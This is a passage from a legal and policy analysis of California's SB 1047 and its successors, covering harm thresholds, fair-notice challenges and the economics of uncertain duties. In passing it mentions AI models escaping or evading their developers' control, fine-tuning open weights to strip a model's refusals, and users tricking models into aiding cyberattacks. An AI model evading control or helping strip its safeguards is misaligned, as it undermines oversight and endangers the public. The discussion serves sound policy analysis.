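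SB 1047 distinguished between a model's ability to cause critical harm and an unreasonable risk that it would. A developer could release a model it found "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, provided that safeguards made the remaining risk reasonable.

The Restatement's reference to "the particular way" of doing something matters a good deal for AI because it means the court would compare a release with a safer release, as well as with no release. A developer might argue that its model's benefits to millions of people, including doctors and vaccine researchers, outweigh a small chance of disaster. Those benefits do not justify leaving in detailed help with dangerous viruses if the developer could have blocked that help and kept nearly all of them.

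The harder problem is estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose everyone agrees that a certain attack would kill 10,000 people. One expert puts the chance that a model will enable it at one in a thousand per year, and another at one in a million. The first estimate implies an average of ten deaths a year, and the second an average of one death a century. Most people would judge those risks very differently, and a court would still have to decide which expert to believe if the bill replaced "unreasonable" with another word.

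The staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee worried that the bill used the idea of reasonableness too often. A duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid "unreasonable risk" sounds doubly vague, but in negligence law the two phrases express nearly the same idea, because a person takes reasonable care by not exposing others to unreasonable risks that they could have foreseen. The repetition probably made the bill harder to read without making the duty much less certain.

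### Fifty thousand small frauds

Suppose a criminal sets up a model to run romance scams and lets it run unsupervised for a year. It cheats 50,000 people out of $10,000 each, for a total of $500 million.

The clause on crimes by a model fits most of these facts well. The model acted with little supervision, its victims lost property, and fraud is a crime that requires intent. The clause did not require the losses to come from one event. The defence would point out that the cyberattack clause refers to a "series" of attacks and this one does not, and ask the court to treat each scam separately. That argument seems weak, because "conduct" can easily describe a year of scams.

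The defence has a slightly better argument about the word "damage". The clause required $500 million of damage but elsewhere distinguished "property damage" from "property loss", and stolen money is lost rather than damaged. A court would probably have rejected this argument too, because the clause expressly included crimes that result in property loss.

The answer changes if people run the scams and use the model only to write their messages. Then the model is not acting with limited human oversight, and no power grid or water system is involved. Only the catch-all remains, and scattered thefts from individuals are not obviously a harm to public safety and security. Many cases fall between these two, such as a gang that approves each new victim but never reads the messages. The text does not define how much supervision is "limited".

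### A fatal crash

If a car company built a self-driving system on a covered model and one of its cars ran a red light and killed two people, this would not be a critical harm under SB 1047. Two deaths are not mass casualties on any ordinary reading, and the damage would be far below $500 million. The families could sue under existing law, which the bill left in place.

Suppose instead that a faulty update makes thousands of the company's cars ignore red lights on the same afternoon, and 300 people die. The casualties are now plainly "mass", and the cars were driving themselves. Whether this is a critical harm depends on criminal law. California has two forms of vehicular manslaughter, and the bill counted only the more serious one, which requires gross rather than ordinary negligence. A human who drove through red lights all afternoon would probably be grossly negligent, but a human who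 misread one confusing signal might not be, and the court would have to decide which driver the software resembled.

A court would also have to determine what the covered model did in the car. If the model steered, it contributed materially to what the car did. If it only talked to passengers about restaurants while other software drove, the exclusion for combined software would apply. If it described road scenes to a separate steering program, the court would need expert testimony on whether its contribution was material.

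### Obscure virology papers

A user asks a model how to make a virus more contagious. The model draws on forty specialist papers, all free to read online, and fills the gaps between them to produce a working method. The user then follows that method to start an epidemic.

Before August 2024, a developer might have replied that everything in the answer was public. The August amendments added the words "by an ordinary person" to address this, and Calvin gave an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers as an example of what they brought within the definition. The text supports him, because the test is whether "the information" the model produced was available elsewhere, and the finished method was not available even if each of its parts was.

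The bill did not say whether the ordinary person was someone who can use a search engine but has never opened a scientific journal, or someone with a biology degree and time to search. The word "reasonably" suggests that some effort is allowed, but not how much. It is also unclear whether a paper is "accessible" to somebody who can download it but cannot understand it. If the model had only explained one published method in plainer language, the developer would have had a fair argument that the information was already accessible. The Attorney General would have replied that people could not use the method without the explanation.

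### An altered open-weight model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and change them. Suppose someone downloads such a model, spends $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove its refusals, and uses it to plan a biological weapons attack.

The person who altered the model would not have been a "developer" under the bill, because the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. The original developer would have kept its duties, and its tests would have had to account for such changes.

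Read literally, however, the final text leaves out the $50,000 copy. It extended the developer's duties to "derivatives" of a covered model, which included copies that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost of *more* than $10 million. The drafters probably meant the dollar figure to be part of the upper limit, above which a copy became a new covered model with a new developer. A court could have read the text that way, or held that the original model had materially enabled the attack whatever the copy's status.

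The developer might also have argued that its model made no difference because the attacker could have used an equally capable model that another company had already published. It could hardly have argued that the attacker might have built one from scratch, since covered models cost more than $100 million to train. Under the bill, another covered model did not count as an alternative source of public information, but there was no such rule for other kinds of help. In those cases, a court would have had to decide whether to compare what happened with a world without this one model or a world without any model like it.

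Even if the attack was a critical harm that the model had materially enabled, the developer would not automatically have been liable. The Attorney General would still have had to show that the developer broke a duty, perhaps by publishing the weights despite knowing how cheaply anyone could remove the safeguards.

### Harm thresholds after SB 1047

Later bills rewrote the definition. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December with amendments that gave it the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill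 after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's test for when the government could block a model.

| Text | People | Money | Source of the harm | Link to the model, or type of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (2024) | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million of damage; no figure for weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited oversight; other harms of comparable severity | Caused or materially enabled |
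| RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Caused or materially enabled |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in a single incident | More than $1 billion in a single incident | Expert-level help with the same four types of weapon; cyberattacks or crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention; a model evading control | Foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute |
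| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; a model escaping its developer's control | Foreseeable and imminent risk |

SB 1047 used the figures to describe what a developer had to guard against, and so did the first version of the RAISE Act. That version also banned deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The ban, which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes, closely resembled SB 1047's. SB 53 uses the figures to identify the risks that a developer's published safety framework must address. Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when officials can stop a model.

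The later texts are more definite about how large a harm must be, replacing "mass casualties" with a number and dropping the catch-all. The amended text from the New York State Senate also refers to "damage to, or loss of, property", which settles the argument about stolen money. In SB 53, the human crimes that count are murder, assault, extortion and theft. Manslaughter is not listed, so the red-light example would probably fall outside the clause on crimes.

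These gains are more useful to a court after a disaster, when investigators can count the dead, than to a developer before one. No test can distinguish a model that could help kill 60 people from one that could help kill only 40, so a threshold of 50 deaths does little to help a developer decide whether to release a model.

Other changes narrowed the definition. SB 53 doubles the dollar threshold. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human intervention, whereas SB 1047 also covered attacks in which a model gave human hackers precise instructions. SB 53 also requires a "single incident", which would probably exclude the 50,000 scams unless a court treated a year of fraud as one incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left this phrase out. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill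 introduced in July 2026, includes it, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The definition became wider in a few respects. SB 53 covers a model evading the control of its developer or user, even if the model commits no crime. It also covers cyberattacks on targets other than critical infrastructure. Gluck points out that the amended RAISE Act no longer requires the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, or the activities to be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm.

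SB 53's exclusion for public information is narrower than SB 1047's in one respect and broader in another. It applies if the information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". Forty scattered papers are not similar in form to a finished method, so the exclusion more clearly fails to cover the virology case. But it does apply if one forgotten thesis contains the entire method, whereas under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have argued that no ordinary person would find the thesis. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) has similar wording but specifies a source other than a "foundation model", a term for general-purpose models of any size, so a developer could not rely on a smaller model's answers to claim the exclusion.

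The later texts all still contain standards that require judgment. SB 53 replaces "unreasonable risk" with "foreseeable and material risk," but somebody still has to decide what is material. The terms "expert-level" help and "meaningful" human intervention need the same kind of interpretation. The Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026, also relies on such language. It defines catastrophic risk by "significant death, injury, or damage" and refers readers to SB 53 for a definition (Anthropic, 2026).

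"Imminent" in Anthropic's draft is the most restrictive of these terms. A model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen over two years may pose an unreasonable risk today, but it is hard to call the attack imminent. The draft's list of sources also omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

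Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had taken the thresholds directly from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and argues that the thresholds had always been a compromise between industry, which wanted them higher, and people worried about AI, who wanted them lower. He thinks the complaint that they were too high was always valid.

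## The complaint that the duty gives no fair notice

Opponents of SB 1047 said it would punish developers for breaking a law whose requirements they could not know in advance. In the United States, this can also be a legal argument. The Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a court may strike down a statute that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. A developer sued under the bill could have asked a court to strike it down on this ground.

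### Complaints about earlier drafts

Several of the best-known complaints concerned wording that was later removed. In April 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would have to report a model's "unsafe behavior" although the bill did not define "unsafe". The final text dropped that word and instead required developers to report any autonomous behaviour that no user had asked for, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

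Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded Google Brain, wrote *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* while the bill still had its perjury clause. He pointed out that leading researchers were unsure what harms models might cause, and asked how a team of developers could certify the answer under threat of prison. The legislature removed that clause in August.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill a "chillingly vague enforcement regime". The phrase appears in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, an undated campaign page by the trade group Chamber of Progress. The page also attacks the requirement to certify that a model had no "hazardous capability". The legislature abandoned that test in June, but the National Venture Capital Association still quoted it in a letter of 6 August (NVCA, 2024).

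Two other letters that month criticised "reasonable assurance". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote on 2 August that the bill was "rife with ambiguities". The firm noted that the bill's definition ruled out certainty but did not otherwise explain the phrase. Mozilla's *SB 1047 Letter* (2024), which EleutherAI and Hugging Face joined on 8 August, called the same definition "open-ended" and asked the legislature to improve it in consultation with open-source developers, academics and businesses. On 19 August the legislature replaced the phrase with "reasonable care".

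Andreessen Horowitz also complained that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence used undefined words such as "outputs", "influence" and "environments". This objection is weak because every definition uses words it does not define, and the bill's size thresholds already kept ordinary software outside the safety duties.

### Complaints about the final text

In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, wrote that after the August amendments the bill "still sets out murky compliance standards" and mandated AI safety standards "that simply do not exist". He argued, for example, that users can trick nearly any model into helping with a cyberattack, so a developer's legal position would depend on how a court read "precise instructions". He feared that developers would in practice face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm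 however careful they had been.

On 30 August, SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade associations, asked for a veto, arguing that safety metrics "remain in their infancy" and that the bill would create "perpetually uncertain liability". *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, from the American Enterprise Institute, described reasonableness standards as "notoriously tricky to define".

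The amendments also did not resolve one of Ng's objections. A developer might release a model with safeguards that it sincerely thinks are reasonable. A few years later, after opinion has shifted, an aggressive prosecutor might persuade a jury that they were not. Ng could not see how a developer could protect itself today against that future jury.

In February 2025, after the veto, CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* named "critical harm", "reasonable care" and "covered model" as examples of vagueness or overbreadth. "Covered model" is an odd choice, since the bill defined it by numbers, and CalChamber's main complaint was that size is a poor guide to danger. Its question about "reasonable care" was better. If a developer can never rule out that a third party will use its model to build a weapon, when would it be reasonable to go ahead? Under the bill, the remaining risk had to be reasonable,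 not zero. This answers the question, but it may not help a developer that can't estimate the risk.

Opponents made the same complaint about New York's RAISE Act. In October 2025, before the governor signed an amended version, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* that the act required safeguards "without any criteria for what an appropriate safeguard is".

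### The argument in three premises

These complaints add up to an argument:

1. A law that punishes people must let them find out what it requires.
2. People can find out what "reasonable care" requires in an industry only from that industry's accepted practice.
3. Frontier AI has no accepted safety practice.

It would follow that no developer could know what the bill required.

Supporters disputed the third premise. *Setting the Record Straight*, their reply to the House Democrats who opposed the bill, pointed out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published detailed recommendations on managing the risks of foundation models in July 2024. It added that many leading companies had already promised the White House that they would mitigate risks before release. But a promise to mitigate risks does not specify how much mitigation is enough, and Anthropic had found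 even its own framework ambiguous in practice. By 2024 developers broadly agreed on which kinds of precautions to take, such as testing for weapons knowledge and securing model weights, but not on how extensive those precautions should be.

The second premise is the weakest, because people can often judge what care requires from how bad an accident would be, how likely it is and how much trouble a precaution would cause. The first person to ship a new explosive by rail has no accepted practice to follow, but knows to keep the crates away from the locomotive's firebox. If a company's own testers report that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, its managers do not need an industry standard to know that they should do something before release. The objection is much stronger for a developer that has tested its model for six weeks and cannot tell whether reasonable care requires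 ten.

That leaves the first premise, which might require that people can work out the answer in every case before they act, or only that they can see roughly where the danger lies. The Supreme Court has repeatedly had to choose between these readings.

### From turpentine to deportation

In 1913 executives of a turpentine company, prosecuted for conspiring to restrain trade, argued that the Sherman Act was too vague to enforce as a criminal law. The Supreme Court had recently read the Act to forbid only undue restraints on competition, so a man might go to prison because his honest judgement of what was undue differed from a jury's.

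Ng made the same objection 111 years later, but this one concerned a law that could send people to prison. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected it in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Edmund Nash v. United States* (1913). He replied that people's legal fate often depends on whether they judged a question of degree the way a jury later does. For example, whether a killing is murder, manslaughter or an accident can depend on how dangerous the act was. According to the official summary in *Nash v. United States* (1913), the executives still won a reversal, but on the separate ground that the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly.

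Eight years later, in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a criminal provision was too vague because it set no ascertainable standard of guilt. Congress had made it a crime to charge "any unjust or unreasonable rate" for necessities, with up to two years in prison. Prosecutors charged the company, a St. Louis grocer, after it sold a 100-pound bag of sugar for $19.50. The opinion reproduced the instructions that trial judges had given in similar cases. A judge in New York told jurors to consider what the dealer had paid but not how far the market had risen since. A judge in Washington State told them that the market value mattered, and that the dealer's original cost was immaterial except as evidence of that value. The government cited *Nash*, but the Court replied that in that case and others like it, the statute's text or its subject had supplied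 "a standard of some sort".

Opponents of SB 1047 could have used this case well, because experts in 2024 disagreed about AI safety testing at least as much as judges in 1920 disagreed about sugar. The judges, however, could not agree what question to put to the jury. Courts applying "reasonable care" know they must ask what a reasonable person would have done about a foreseeable danger, and they disagree about the answer.

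California could not have avoided the problem simply by making the penalties civil. In *A. B. Small Co. v. American Sugar Refining Co.* (1925), the Court refused to enforce the same sugar law in a private contract dispute. It later allowed civil laws more leeway. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a town ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The town had not yet enforced the ordinance, and the shop lost. The Court said that economic regulation faces a looser test, partly because businesses can be expected to read the relevant law before they act and may be able to ask officials what it means. It tolerated more imprecision in civil laws because civil penalties do less damage than criminal ones, and it added that requiring the offender to have acted knowingly reduces the unfairness. But it said that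 a stricter test applies if a law threatens free speech.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the decision that sounds worst for SB 1047. A federal statute imposed at least 15 years in prison on people caught with a gun after three convictions for violent felonies. Its "residual clause" counted as a violent felony any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the clause because it did not give ordinary people fair notice and was so lacking in standards that it invited arbitrary enforcement.

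The clause failed because of how the Court's earlier cases required judges to apply it. As the official summary in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* explains, a judge had to picture the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how risky that imaginary case was, rather than look at what the defendant had done. The government warned that striking the clause down would endanger dozens of laws that use terms such as "substantial risk" and "unreasonable risk". "Not at all," the Court answered, in a passage that Indiana Courts (2015) excerpted. Almost all of those laws concern what a particular person did on a particular occasion, and the Court did not doubt that a legislature may apply a qualitative standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. It quoted Holmes in *Nash* for support.

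SB 1047's penalties would have depended on what a real developer did with a real model. The developer's lawyer could reply that the risk was still hypothetical, because nobody had ever caused a catastrophe with a frontier model. This would have been a fair point in a suit to block a release, when the court would have to predict the harm, but a much weaker one in a suit for penalties after people had died.

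The justices have also disagreed about how much vagueness to allow in civil laws. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a clause, much like the one in *Johnson*, that the government used to deport noncitizens. Four of the five justices in the majority applied the strict test because deportation is so severe. The fifth, Justice Neil Gorsuch, would have looked closely at civil laws more generally, as UC Davis School of Law's *Opinion analysis* explains. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Justice Gorsuch on collateral consequences and due process* quotes him as writing that civil penalties are now often "far more severe than those found in many criminal statutes". His examples included fines meant to confiscate rather than compensate. A penalty of 10 per cent of training costs might well be such a fine. However, no other justice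 joined his opinion, and even the strict test requires only fair notice, which a negligence standard may well provide.

Andreessen Horowitz's letter cited three other vagueness decisions, none of which involved a duty of care. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), regulators had found broadcasters in breach of a policy adopted after the broadcasts. *United States v. Davis* (2019) struck down another residual clause, this one in a criminal gun law. In *Butcher v. Knudsen* (2022), a federal appeals court struck down a state's registration requirement for political committees, which affected political speech. These cases show that vague laws can be void, but they are little help in judging a civil duty to take reasonable care.

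### "Reasonable" data security

The closest comparison is data security, where companies have made nearly the same argument about another new and technical risk. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card details from hundreds of thousands of customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued under a law against "unfair" business practices. The law does not mention computers, but it covers any practice likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security measures the law required.

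In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Wyndham, holding that the company was entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant but not to a list of security measures. For a civil law regulating business, it was enough that Wyndham could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. The statute required companies to weigh the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of better security. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had failed to use firewalls at critical points and had left default passwords in place, and the company had certainly been warned by the time of the third attack. The court acknowledged that some cases would be borderline, but held that due process does not require a law to be precise enough to eliminate them all.

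SB 1047 looks fairly safe under *Wyndham*. But the FTC generally cannot collect a civil penalty for a first violation of the unfairness law, whereas California could have collected one under SB 1047. Wyndham had also ignored well-known precautions. A court might be less comfortable penalizing a developer that took every precaution its competitors took, only because experts later said the whole industry had done too little.

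*LabMD v. FTC* (2018), sometimes cited for the opposite conclusion, decided the separate question of whether an agency's order was specific enough to enforce. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed file-sharing software that exposed the records of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to maintain a "reasonably designed" security programme. The federal appeals court in Atlanta set the order aside because it required LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" without requiring or prohibiting any specific act. The judges imagined a later hearing at which the FTC's expert says the programme lacks a necessary measure and the company's expert disagrees. They reasoned that a court could not fairly punish LabMD for omitting a measure the order had never mentioned.

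The judges assumed for the sake of argument that careless data security could violate the unfairness law, and they did not hold that the law itself was too vague. *LabMD* would therefore have limited what California could win in court more than the duty the state could impose. A judge persuaded by *LabMD* might order a developer to repeat a named test or keep a model offline until it had fixed a particular fault. The judge would probably refuse to order the developer merely to "take reasonable care", because a developer that guessed wrong about what that required could be in contempt of court.

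### The core duty and the catch-all harm

SB 1047's core duty would probably have survived a vagueness challenge. It applied to large companies that could afford lawyers, it carried civil penalties, and courts had used the phrase "reasonable care" for well over a century. The California Legislature also listed four considerations for judging care, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models. Developers had to publish their protocols, so each could have read its competitors'. The considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so they gave developers guidance, but a developer that followed it could still have been found in breach.

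The best argument on the other side would combine the size of the penalties with the lack of any required mental state. If a model's training compute cost $1 billion, even a first penalty could reach $100 million, even if the developer honestly thought it had complied. A court that shared Gorsuch's views might find this troubling. Still, the penalty clause required actual harm or an imminent threat, and a developer could calculate the maximum penalty in advance. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a case about punitive damages, the Supreme Court held that people must have fair notice of how severe a penalty may be, and the bill was unusually exact about that.

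The catch-all for "other grave harms" of "comparable severity" would have been more open to a vagueness challenge. Like the clause in *Johnson*, it followed a list of dissimilar examples with a general phrase. But a court would have compared an actual disaster with the listed examples, rather than imagining a typical case as in *Johnson*, and could have read the clause narrowly to save it. A conventional bombing that killed 200 people would clearly have qualified. If the Attorney General had used the clause against a developer whose model set off a market crash, the developer could have argued strongly that it had no warning. Even if the court had ruled for that developer or struck down the clause, it could still have enforced the rest of the bill against developers of models that help with nerve agents.

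### Whether releasing a model is speech

The vagueness test would be stricter if a court treated a model, or its release, as protected speech. Chamber of Progress argued that the Supreme Court had recognised programming language as speech in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), and that the bill was therefore an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. But those cases concerned indecent material online and violent video games, respectively, and neither decided whether code is speech.

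Lower courts have come closer. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government was regulating what the program did, not what it expressed. SB 1047 addressed what models could do, so *Corley* favours the state. The developer's position would be strongest for published weights, which researchers study and adapt, and for the words a chatbot produces. Courts had barely begun to consider these questions. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage of the case that a chatbot's output was speech,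 and let a mother's negligence claim over her son's death go forward.

In March 2025, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal judge in San Jose temporarily blocked California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which regulates online services that children are likely to use. She ruled mainly on free-speech grounds but also found some of the act's terms probably too vague. One provision barred companies from using a child's data in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. People disagree about what is good for a child, and the answer may differ for a toddler and a seventeen-year-old. SB 1047 dealt with harms such as mass-casualty attacks, which almost nobody disputes are harmful. Its difficulty was how much precaution it required, and negligence law at least offers a method for deciding that.

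Even if a court had found that models are speech, the duty of care might have survived. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed states to hold newspapers liable for negligently defaming private individuals, though it restricted the damages. If a publisher can be expected to know what care requires before it prints a story, "reasonable care" is clear enough for at least some activities that involve speech. The stricter test would threaten the catch-all and "precise instructions" more than the duty of care, since both could affect what a model is allowed to tell people.

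### "Reasonable care is already the law"

Supporters' favourite reply, which Brookings also made, was that developers already owed this duty under tort law. Mowshowitz imagined a catastrophe under current law, after which a careless developer would be sued, would probably lose, and might have to pay massive punitive damages. Under SB 1047, the main differences would be that the court would have the developer's published protocol and the Attorney General would clearly have the right to sue.

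This is a strong constitutional argument, because if "reasonable care" were too vague to enforce, much of American accident law would be unenforceable too. It is less convincing as practical reassurance, since a developer that doesn't know what negligence law requires learns nothing from a statute that requires the same thing. Centuries of decisions about carriages, surgery and factories supply a method for judging care, but by 2024 courts had decided almost nothing about how to test a frontier model.

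Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability is narrower than supporters claimed. Contracts govern most software use, and California courts generally do not let one party to a contract sue the other in negligence for purely financial losses. This is correct, but it mostly does not apply to the disasters in the bill. People killed by an engineered virus have no contract with the company whose model helped design it, and their injuries are not purely financial. The firm's argument is stronger for some of the $500 million losses, such as those of a business customer whose own AI agent emptied its accounts.

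Its second answer was stronger. The bill let a public official seek penalties tied to the cost of training, and the letter described these remedies as "well beyond existing tort law". In an ordinary negligence suit, compensation depends on what the victim lost. Under the bill, a violation that injured one person could carry the same maximum penalty as one that injured thousands, if the models had cost the same to train. That matters for fair notice because courts tolerate less vagueness as punishment becomes harsher.

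But California already lets a public official enforce a reasonableness standard in data security. Its Civil Code requires businesses that hold certain personal information to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices", and the Attorney General can sue those that do not. SB 1047's requirement for "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" closely resembled this one. The bill was more novel in applying this approach to risks that nobody had much experience of preventing.

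### Constitutional and still badly drafted

A statute can meet the Constitution's low standard for fair notice and still leave a conscientious company's lawyers disagreeing about what it requires, so some of the opponents' complaints are better understood as criticism of the drafting. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's requirements as "not onerous" but expected "further refinements to the bill's terminology". Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, which supported the bill, conceded that it left some uncertainty about compliance and that "there aren't bright lines" in AI safety even for developers doing their best. It defended "reasonable care" as a flexible response to that problem.

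Flexibility justifies leaving the amount of care open, but it does not explain every unclear phrase. SB 1047 required developers to "take reasonable care to ensure, to the extent reasonably possible" that people could trace a model's actions back to that model. The second "reasonably" adds very little to the first. Legislators could also have defined "mass casualties" with a number without making the duty less adaptable to new technology, as California did in SB 53 a year later.

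The legislature could also have reserved the highest penalties for developers that knew of a danger or recklessly ignored it, and let the Attorney General seek damages or a court order for ordinary carelessness. The final text gave auditors similar protection, penalising them for most breaches of their auditing duties only if they acted intentionally or "with reckless disregard". Developers had no such protection, although their penalties could be far larger. With it, a developer that made an honest mistake about how much testing was enough would have had less to fear. *Hoffman Estates* suggests that the change would also have made the bill easier to defend in court.

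The bill could also have let developers submit their protocols and learn whether the state thought them adequate. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a business's ability to get an official answer before it acts counts in a law's favour. SB 1047 required developers to consider guidance from NIST, the state and other bodies, but it had no procedure for getting such an answer. Ball worried that the state's guidance would become unofficial rules, but those might have been welcome to a developer whose main complaint was that it could not tell what the law required.

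## The claim that uncertain duties chill development

A law can give constitutionally fair notice and still frighten the companies that must obey it. Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that developers who could not tell what the bill required would delay models, keep them off the market or leave California, and that open-weight models would be affected most. Economists have a theory of how companies respond to uncertain duties, and they have some evidence from other industries.

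### Uncertainty and strictness

Suppose one law requires ten weeks of safety testing before release, and another requires "reasonable" testing, which a developer's lawyers think a court might interpret as anything from six weeks to fourteen. The laws are about equally strict, but the second leaves the developer unsure how much testing is enough. If the chilling claim is right, developers will release fewer models under the second law than under the first, or release them later. If releases fell under a clear law that required 30 weeks of testing, that would show only that strict rules reduce releases, not that uncertainty does.

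If uncertainty about a duty chills development, legislators can write a clearer law without giving up any safety. If the duty's strictness chills development, clearer drafting will not help, and the complaint is really that the law demands too much.

Uncertain duties would probably have a larger effect on open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter soon after learning that its precautions were inadequate, but a company that has published the weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. It may also be liable for what people do with altered copies while earning nothing from the downloads. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, supported the bill and wanted it to go further, but he conceded that it might substantially inhibit open-source development, because developers would worry that regulators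 would call the practice "inappropriate". He thought the danger of publishing such models justified this. However, a clear ban on publishing dangerous weights would also inhibit open releases. To show that uncertainty is to blame, opponents would need cases in which developers held back open models that a court would have accepted.

The threat to leave California is the least convincing part of the prediction. As Wiener pointed out in August 2024, the bill was not limited to companies headquartered in the state. A developer that moved its offices to Texas but kept its Californian customers would probably have gained little.

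### Too much care or too little

Richard Craswell and John Calfee worked out the standard model of uncertain duties in two papers, *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) and the more mathematical *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), which appeared in a journal in 1986. They assumed that a company maximises its expected profit and does not mind risk for its own sake. They also assumed that the company knows how likely each possible standard of care is, but not which one a court will apply.

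An uncertain duty affects a company's incentive to take care in two opposite ways. A careless company might escape liability, which weakens the incentive. But each extra precaution also makes the company less likely to have to pay for any harm that still occurs, which gives it a private reason to take care beyond preventing harm.

Suppose a developer can spend $0, $10 million, $20 million or $30 million on care, and that expected harm (the size of the possible harm times its probability) would be $100 million, $60 million, $45 million or $40 million respectively. Spending $20 million is best for society because it gives the lowest total of care and expected harm, $65 million. If everyone knew that the law required exactly $20 million of care, the developer would spend that amount, because spending less would make it liable for the harm and spending more would gain it nothing.

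Now suppose the developer is unsure what a court will require. In one case, the chance that a court holds it liable falls steeply as it takes more care, from 1 to 0.9, 0.5 and then 0.1. In another, the chance starts low and falls slowly, from 0.3 to 0.25, 0.2 and then 0.15. The table shows the developer's expected cost (its spending on care plus its expected liability) in each case.

| Care ($ million) | Expected harm | Cost to society | Developer's cost, steep case | Developer's cost, flat case |
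|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 + 1 × 100 = 100 | 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64 | 10 + 0.25 × 60 = **25** |
| 20 | 45 | **65** | 20 + 0.5 × 45 = 42.5 | 20 + 0.2 × 45 = 29 |
| 30 | 40 | 70 | 30 + 0.1 × 40 = **34** | 30 + 0.15 × 40 = 36 |

In the steep case the developer spends $30 million, which is too much because the last $10 million prevents only $5 million of harm. The developer spends it anyway because it cuts its expected liability by $18.5 million. In the flat case the developer spends $10 million, which is too little because another $10 million would prevent $15 million of harm. The developer doesn't spend it because it would save only $6 million. Uncertainty can therefore make developers too cautious or too careless.

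The general condition is short. Let *H* be the expected harm and *p* the chance of liability, both at the level of care that is best for society. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. The developer will want to take still more care if

(fall in *p* per extra dollar of care) × *H* > 1 − *p*.

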